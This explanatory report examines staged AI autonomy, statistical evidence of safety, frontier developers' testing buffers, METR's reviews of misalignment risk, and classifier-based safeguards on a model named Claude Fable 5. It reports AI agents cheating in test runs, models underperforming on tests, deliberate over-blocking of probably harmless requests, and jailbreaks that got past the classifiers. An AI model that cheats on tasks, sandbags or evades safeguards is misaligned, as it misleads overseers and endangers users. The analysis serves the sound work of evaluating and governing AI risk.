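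Gray Swan, a security startup, measures cheating directly. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Even the lowest rate adds up over many runs, like the risk of an unsafe reply in a long chat. With an independent chance c per run, the chance of at least one case in n runs is 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ:

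| Model | One run | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A cap on task length could even make cheating more likely. If a company splits one long run into 69 short ones and the rate of cheating stays at 0.8% per run, the chance of at least one case rises from 0.8% to 42%. Short tasks may give agents less reason to cheat, which would lower the rate, but a company would have to measure that separately from the success rate.

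The table assumes that runs are independent, and they probably aren't. An average cheating rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that the model cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a company whose work resembles that one scenario would have an 89% chance of seeing the model cheat within ten runs, while a company whose work resembles the others might never see it.

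Failures at ordinary tasks also cluster this way. Nguyen and Fithian allow for correlation between repeated runs in their preferred model, and GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon. A company that runs an agent twice and compares the answers may catch an occasional slip, but on tasks like these the second run will fail too.

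## Autonomy granted in stages: automated driving and AI prescribing

A company can lift its own limit on the length of its agents' tasks whenever it likes, but for some other systems, public authorities have set the limits and then relaxed them in steps. An international rule at first limited self-steering cars to 60 km/h, and Utah lets AI programs prescribe medicine, at first only with a doctor's approval. Tight limits at the start keep early mistakes small, but showing that a system is ready for the next stage can take far more cases than the early stages provide.

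### From 60 to 130 km/h

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on a motorway while the driver does something else but stays ready to take over. It came into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) records that the original version applied to motorways at speeds up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant traffic jams. It also confined the systems to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier against oncoming traffic. The systems therefore faced fewer kinds of hazard, mainly the vehicle in front and vehicles cutting in.

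A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a crash at 130 km/h involves (130/60)², or about 4.7, times as much energy as one at 60 km/h. The car also travels farther before the driver notices a problem. Under the regulation, a driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts to stop by itself.

| Speed | Energy, compared with 60 km/h | Fall with the same impact speed | Distance covered in 10 seconds | Distance to stop, braking at 5 m/s² |
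|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 1 | 14 m | 167 m | 28 m |
| 95 km/h | 2.5 | 35 m | 264 m | 70 m |
| 130 km/h | 4.7 | 66 m | 361 m | 130 m |

The original rule required sensors with a forward range of at least 46 metres. That is enough for a car travelling at 60 km/h to stop, including 18 metres for the system to react. At 130 km/h the car would need almost three times the distance, so raising the speed limit also required better sensors.

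Germany proposed a 130 km/h limit in September 2020, four months before the regulation took effect. Experts from ten other countries and the European Commission were "rather supportive", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). Governments adopted the change in June 2022, and it applied from January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 157* (2022) also lists accompanying rules for changing lanes, bringing the car to a safe stop, reacting to emergency vehicles and collecting data.

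Driving Vision News reports that the amendment built on experience in various countries, but very little of that can have come from customers' cars. Germany's vehicle authority approved the first system under the regulation, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, in December 2021, and Mercedes started selling it in May 2022, a month before the vote. The case for 130 km/h therefore rested on engineering analysis and extra requirements, much like the case for a large reactor uprate, and very little on a safe record at 60 km/h.

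Carmakers have been slower than the regulators. In 2021 Honda leased about a hundred cars in Japan, under Japanese rules, with a similar system that worked only up to about 50 km/h. BMW offered one in its 7 Series from 2024, limited to 60 km/h. Germany approved Drive Pilot for 95 km/h in December 2024, provided the car stays in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, reportedly because few buyers wanted it and it cost a lot to build. These companies chose limits below the legal one, so the regulation has produced little evidence about how such cars behave at 130 km/h.

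### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company for up to a year, and can extend the waiver at most twice, by a year each time. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first medical pilot under such a waiver. Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It cannot change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled one.

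The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan in which physicians would check the first 250 patients' renewals before they went out and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards. They would then check a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

An initial 250 renewals across 190 drugs would average little more than one per drug, so a dangerous mistake with a particular drug might never have come up. The state has since partly fixed this. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

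Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when a physician still reviewed every case. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician looked at cases where the first wanted more information. The agreement figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as correct when either physician approved it.

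The 97% figure is too generous because only the disagreements got a second review, which could raise the score but never lower it. Some of the renewals that the first physician approved might also have failed a second review. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The results also show that a single physician's verdict is an unreliable measure of error, since in most of the cases reviewed twice, the second physician disagreed with the first one's request.

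Physicians also thought 31% of the system's refusals were overly cautious, or about 9 of every 100 requests. For a first phase, an unnecessary refusal is the better kind of mistake, because the patient can still see a doctor.

About three months into the pilot, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found ways someone might deliberately misuse the system, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

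### The doctors' objections

In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, saying it had learned of the partnership only after the system went live. State officials replied that they vet every company's safety plan thoroughly, and later set up a working group with the board. The head of the American Medical Association had warned in January that using AI without physicians' input puts patients and doctors at risk.

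According to Dinsmore, a legal worry behind these objections is that the system makes clinical judgements the law reserves for licensed professionals. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law technically forbid AI programs from handling prescriptions. Utah waived its own rules, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

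Supporters can point to the pilot's safeguards, which *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in JAMA Health Forum, calls meaningful. The paper also notes that patients struggle to get renewals because of cost and a shortage of doctors. The board's complaint about timing is still hard to answer. If its members had seen the plan first, they might well have noticed that 250 renewals were too few for 190 drugs.

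### A short list of acne creams

Nolla Health's pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further, because its AI issues first prescriptions. An adult in Utah fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the system chooses from a short list of skin treatments, including tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is pregnant, is breastfeeding or has severe acne.

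The company described the stages in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), and the state's account largely agrees:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
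| 3 | All later ones | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every side effect or referral | – |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different schedule, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. A severe adverse event sends every prescription back to a physician for approval.

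The 95% test is imprecise when it covers only 100 patients. A system whose long-run agreement rate with physicians is 90% has about a 6% chance of scoring at least 95%. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases, but a system with a true rate of exactly 96% would still fail about one time in five. The result also depends on how agreement is defined. Doctronic's renewals score 91% under one definition, which would fail the same test, and 97% under another, which would pass.

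### What a clean record can prove

Suppose each prescription has the same small probability p of containing a serious error, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no serious errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n × p is 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So after n cases without a serious error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

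| Clean cases in a row | Error rate is probably below | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nolla's first stage |
| 250 | 1.2% | One group of drugs in Doctronic's first phase |
| 500 | 0.6% | Nolla's first two stages |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | What it takes to show a rate below one in ten thousand |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, but a clean record of that length can't show it. A single error raises the last requirement to about 47,000 cases. The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, 500 clean reviews give a limit of 1.2% instead of 0.6%.

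The problem is worse for rare kinds of patient. If five of Nolla's first 100 patients are pregnant and the system turns all five away, its chance of missing a pregnancy could still be as high as 45%, because only five cases tested that safeguard.

The short drug list probably does more for safety than the stages do. If the true error rate were 3%, the next 400 patients would receive about 12 bad prescriptions. For an acne cream, most of those would mean sore skin or a wasted month, but for a heart drug they could kill someone. The stages mainly guard against a system that is much worse than expected, and 100 cases are enough for that, because serious errors would almost certainly show up if the system made them one time in ten.

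### Hundreds of millions of miles

The best-known version of this calculation is about cars. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show that it was probably no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

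Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show whether automated cars were as safe as human drivers before the cars went on sale. Commercial fleets have since driven far more miles. By September 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That was still less than half of the 275 million miles needed without a death, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-four chance of driving 127 million miles without one.

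Less severe crashes provide evidence sooner because they are more common. At the injury rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 77 per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Waymo calculated that over its 127 million miles it had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The company did the comparison itself, but the choice of benchmark alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

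It is still indirect evidence about deaths. Among human drivers, injuries and deaths tend to rise and fall together, but an automated car might drive very well in ordinary traffic and still occasionally do something no person would. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, a fault that millions of miles with few injuries had not ruled out. The robotaxis also operate under American rules and with different equipment, so their record does little to support allowing 130 km/h under Regulation 157.

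### When the model changes midway

All these calculations assume that p stays the same, but developers keep changing their systems. Waymo's 127 million miles came from many versions of its software. If Nolla replaced its model after 400 clean cases, the count would, strictly speaking, go back to zero.

That is often too strict. Nolla could run the stored questionnaires and face scans through the new model. If it gave the same recommendation in 390 of 400 old cases, the physicians' verdicts on those would still apply, and the physicians would need to review only the other ten. This works only if the company did not use the same cases to improve the new model, since a model can do well on cases it has learned from. Reusing old records is much harder with cars, because a car that brakes earlier changes what everybody around it does next. The old recording no longer shows what would have happened,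 and the developer has to rely on a simulation.

Doctronic's refusals show how improving a system can make earlier evidence about it less useful. One of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Of every 100 requests, the old version refused about 28, and physicians agreed with about 19 of those refusals. A less cautious version should approve the other nine, but it may also approve some of the 19. The 91% agreement on the old version's approvals can't show how often that would happen, because it doesn't cover any of the refused requests.

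Regulators can at least make sure they know when a system changes. Regulation 157 ties each approval to an identified software version, and a manufacturer needs the authority's agreement for updates that affect the approval. Utah's contract with Nolla, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows changes to the company's plan only in writing and with every party's signature. This requirement covers a switch to a new model only if the plan specifies which model the company uses.

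Even then, there may not be enough time to rebuild the evidence. A pilot in Utah can last three years at most. To collect 30,000 clean cases in that time, physicians would have to review about 830 a month, all from the same version of the model. If they reviewed 10% of prescriptions, the system would have to issue more than 8,000 a month.

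## Safety buffers in AI developers' testing policies

Utah can learn from an AI program's mistakes with acne creams, but it would be too dangerous to learn that way whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Developers of the most capable models therefore test them for dangerous abilities, and some have promised to act when the results approach the danger point. A safety buffer is the gap between the test result that triggers action and the level of ability thought to be dangerous.

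### Why the alarm has to be early

A developer tests a model only now and then, so the model can cross a threshold between tests. People also keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, for example by giving it a web browser or having it check its own work. Someone who stole a model could use techniques that didn't exist when the developer tested it. A test can also miss an ability the model already has, either because the testers didn't elicit it well or because the model underperformed.

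### Six times the effective compute

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which took effect that September, set a numerical safety buffer. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and placed Claude 2, then Anthropic's best model, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model came close to the next level before the matching safeguards were ready.

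Anthropic set the buffer in units of effective compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and effective compute is roughly the amount the model would have needed without improvements in training methods. If a company doubles its hardware and finds a technique that halves the calculation required, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic tracked it through measures such as how well a model predicts unseen text. Some developers now propose to cap that measure.

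Anthropic planned to test for ASL-3 after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the warning threshold and the dangerous level. Suppose the threshold is 100 units and the dangerous level is 600. A model tested at 99 units passes, and the next test, at 396 units, triggers the warning. Effective compute can then grow by a factor of about 1.5 (600/396) before it reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic wanted this remaining margin so that training could safely continue during testing.

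This explains why the buffer had to be larger than four, but not why it should be six. The policy made no separate allowance for future techniques. A model counted as ASL-3 if techniques Anthropic already knew could bring out the dangerous ability through extra work costing less than 1% of the model's training budget.

It is also unclear whether the alarm would have gone off at a sixth of the compute at which a model becomes dangerous. To test for autonomy, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as hiding a secret behaviour in an open language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it set off the alarm if it passed at least half the tasks. This threshold was fairly cautious, because if the tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeded on only one attempt in fifteen would have about an even chance of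 setting off the alarm. But Anthropic gave no evidence that a model at this threshold would need six times as much compute to become dangerous.

### How a fourfold buffer runs out

Suppose a developer uses a fourfold safety buffer, setting the alarm at 100 units when the danger starts at 400. A model has just passed its test at 99 units.

| What happens next | Factor | Model's true level |
|---|---|---|
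| Training continues | 2 | 198 |
| Engineers give the model better tools | 1.5 | 297 |
| The test had missed part of what the model could do | 1.5 | 446 |

No single step uses up the buffer, but together they multiply to 4.5. A sixfold buffer would have held in this case.

The factors of 1.5 may be too small. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a finished model, and estimated how much extra training compute would have given the same improvement. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A fivefold gain would take the model from 99 units to 495, past a fourfold buffer but not a sixfold one, and a twentyfold gain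 would take it to 1,980, far past both.

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than new experiments, and each technique helped only with certain tasks. If a developer already uses the best techniques in its tests, the results include their gains, so the buffer has to cover only future gains. The 2023 figures show how large such gains have been, but they can't determine the right buffer for today's models.

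Later measurements suggest that a fixed buffer now runs out quickly. METR's time horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months, so agents tested six months later could do tasks about three times as long. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could recreate some complex programs without seeing the original code, work that would take people weeks. However, there is no reliable way to convert between task length and effective compute.

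A buffer of fixed size also runs out sooner when AI progress speeds up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute and the efficiency of training methods each triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months. If AI tools doubled the pace of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the same buffer would last about five months.

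### Anthropic drops the number

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024. It said the science of testing was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. Staff instead had to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, using informal estimates of how further development would change the results. Anthropic also lengthened the maximum time between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

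The company had not fully followed the old rules. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. More seriously, it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because abilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

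Dropping a number that nobody could justify was honest, but the number had been useful despite the weak evidence for it. Anthropic could check its tests against the number and find that they fell short. It is much harder to tell whether a company has broken a promise to stay "sufficiently far" from danger.

In version 2.0, Anthropic also stopped requiring ASL-3 safeguards for models that showed early signs of self-copying, and required more testing instead. It added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research. In March 2025, version 2.1 split this threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

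In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic began using its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models the same month, and later cited them as evidence that the policy had worked.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause

The rewrite of February 2026 changed much more:

| Version | Buffer | Longest gap between tests or reports | If safeguards are not ready |
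|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | 6 times effective compute | 4 times effective compute or 3 months | Pause training |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | No number | 4 times effective compute or 6 months | Interim protections or a pause |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No number | 6 months between public Risk Reports | No general promise to pause |

Anthropic argued that the danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does, and that if it stopped development while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It therefore turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. In exchange, it began publishing a list of safety goals and Risk Reports, which assess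 the danger from its models.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe another reason for the change. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to announce it. NASA's managers had a similar incentive to find each damaged O-ring acceptable. But this argument applies to any limit that is burdensome to obey.

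Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also think a pause would have been a strong signal that the danger was real, while a worrying paragraph in a Risk Report is easy to ignore. They still came to view the change fairly favourably, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and since 2024 a footnote had let it relax its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. But they remain critical that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

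Version 3.0 also removed an early warning threshold, which was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. It kept only the higher threshold, for dramatic acceleration. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. A complete rewrite of the policy takes longer than two weeks, so the difficulty with Opus 4.6 probably didn't cause the change. Still, the change reduced the safety buffer just as models were approaching the lower threshold.

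Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since, through version 3.4 in July 2026. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Other revisions dealt with what counts as dramatic acceleration. Anthropic would now consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. A steady overall pace would not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help, because Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is likely to continue rather than speed up. It concedes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might also be sensible.

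### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes two capability levels at which OpenAI requires safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it creates a new kind of danger, and the safeguards must be in place even during development. "High" therefore works as an early warning of "Critical", though OpenAI does not quantify the distance between them. OpenAI also gave a warning before the "High" level, describing models like its deep research system as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

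Google DeepMind defines its critical capability levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm through the main routes the company can foresee. Because these levels mark the point of danger, any safety buffer has to come from testing models early enough to detect that they are approaching one.

### What a failed test can prove

If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, the testers know it can do it, but a failure shows only that it failed with their instructions and tools. By the rule of three, 100 failures in a row suggest a success rate below 3%, but only for that setup. Collman, Rogero and Brewer made this a central objection to developers' policies in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published in 2025 as part of a MIRI series. They argued that developers treat test results as an upper bound on what a model can do, when the results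 give only a lower bound.

The critics also objected that the policies address dangers already identified but don't estimate the total risk. Anthropic, for example, promised to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any substantial threat, but it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand that danger well enough. The critics also noted that Anthropic had deleted its promise to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause.

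Collman and colleagues want companies to publish probabilities, including one for dangers they have not thought of, and to revise them as they learn more. They accept that these numbers would be guesses, as the sixfold buffer was, but want them published so that other people can criticise them. They cite NASA, which publishes its estimates. NASA managers' estimate of the risk to the Shuttle was badly wrong, but Feynman could criticise it only because they had stated it.

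The lower-bound objection is harder to answer, and it gets stronger as models improve. When a model failed at simple parts of a dangerous job, a developer could be fairly sure it could not do the whole job, however good the instructions. Such failures are becoming rarer. Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's tests of research ability that the company relied partly on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not replace an entry-level colleague. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the blog rud.is, says the company's best task-based tests of automated research no longer show differences between one model and the next.

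Harder tests take a lot of work to prepare. Timing two specialists on each of fifty week-long tasks would take about 4,000 hours, and models might be able to do the tasks before the specialists had finished.

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, instead of waiting for proof that one had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, and a developer that acts this way does not need as precise a test.

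### METR's reviews

In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". In its second report, in August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld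 from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A safety margin that relies on a model's limited capability shrinks whenever the developer improves the model. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model capable of causing one, an attempt by that model, and a failure of the safeguards. With made-up probabilities of 1%, 10% and 20%, the overall risk is 0.02%. If a new model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1%. To get back to 0.02%, the developer would have to make attempts or safeguard failures fifty times rarer. Developers do add safeguards, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 by sending risky requests to a weaker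 model. But they would need evidence that the new safeguards offset the model's added capability.

Anthropic expects that limited ability will eventually stop working as an argument for a model's safety. Its policy allows a safety case to rest heavily on a model's limits at first, but calls for evidence about monitoring and the model's behaviour as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument on misalignment with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists among its limitations that abilities might change suddenly with scale. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

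METR had much more access to Anthropic's data for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low on 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then, almost four months before the review came out.

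## Claude Fable 5: sending risky requests to a weaker model

Anthropic could no longer rely on its models' limited abilities to protect against deliberate misuse. By June 2026 its best model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company wanted to sell it to everyone. It therefore used other AI programs to check each request and send the risky ones to a weaker model, rather than limiting the best model itself.

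### One model, two products

In April 2026 Anthropic let a small group of security teams and software providers use its Claude Mythos Preview model to help secure important software. It withheld the model from everyone else because attackers could misuse it. In one test, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a program that exploits a publicly known flaw in Windows.

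On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to the organisations that already had the preview, and planned similar access for selected biologists.

Fable 5 relies on classifiers, smaller AI programs that flag potentially harmful requests. Anthropic set them to catch requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a copy of it). When a classifier catches a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic considers this a far better experience than a refusal.

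The limit on biology was the least precise. Anthropic blocked almost the whole subject rather than hold back the entire model while it worked out which requests to block. Earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. Without any training for the task, its new model had beaten specialised programs at predicting how a genetic change would affect a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists need that skill, and so might someone designing a dangerous virus.

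Early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. Like Microsoft's figures on long Bing chats, this measures how much the limit inconveniences people rather than how much danger it removes. It is also an average across users, so someone who uses Fable to plan holidays may never see a fallback, while a virologist would have seen one in nearly every session.

Anthropic also limited help with building advanced AI, and at first users could not see when this happened. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that Fable 5 would answer such requests itself, but less effectively. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to do this without telling users. Anthropic soon switched to visible fallbacks. Researchers testing a model with invisible limits also can't tell a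 real weakness from an imposed one.

### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

Many requests about computer security could come from either a defender or an attacker. Anthropic sorts them into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block |
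| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying logs | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

The classifiers let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. They deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic calls this band the "safety margin". *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users.

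An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, and both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful. The classifier blocks every request that scores above a threshold:

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) | Harmful requests missed (of 100) |
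|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 16 |
| 1 | 1,571 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 4,950 | 0.1 |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 blocks about 100 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it catches. Lowering it from 1 to 0 blocks about 1,600 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one.

A wide margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. Suppose a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score by 1.5 on average. With a threshold of 2, 69% of the disguised requests get through, compared with 31% at a threshold of 1 and about 7% at a threshold of 0. But if each attempt has an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times will get through at least once about half the time. Anthropic therefore required 30 days of data retention for these models, partly to detect attacks that spread over many requests.

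Anthropic has not published the scores or thresholds for Fable 5, so outsiders can't draw up the same table for the real classifiers. They know the margin is wider than before, but not how wide it is or how many harmful requests still get through.

### Testing the barrier

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. They found none in over 1,000 hours. Another outside partner tried harmful one-question requests using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

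If every hour of testing were equally productive, the rule of three would suggest that finding a universal jailbreak takes at least 333 hours of work on average. A thousand attackers could put in that much work in twenty minutes. But some testers are much better than others. Xander Davies of the British government's AI Security Institute reported that his team had a jailbreak for single questions "within a few hours of access". SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes him as adding that after two more days it sometimes worked for several steps of a cyberattack by an AI agent. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

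The institute had earlier bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly, although the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models. Anthropic thought that preventing every jailbreak of Fable 5 was probably impossible, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

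### The suspension in June

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the White House that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

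The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the administration called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei declined.

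At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order under export control law barring foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

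The order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic already supplied to its partners without the cybersecurity safeguards, so a way around Fable's classifiers gave those partners nothing new. The order makes more sense if the government was worried about the underlying model. An official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos.

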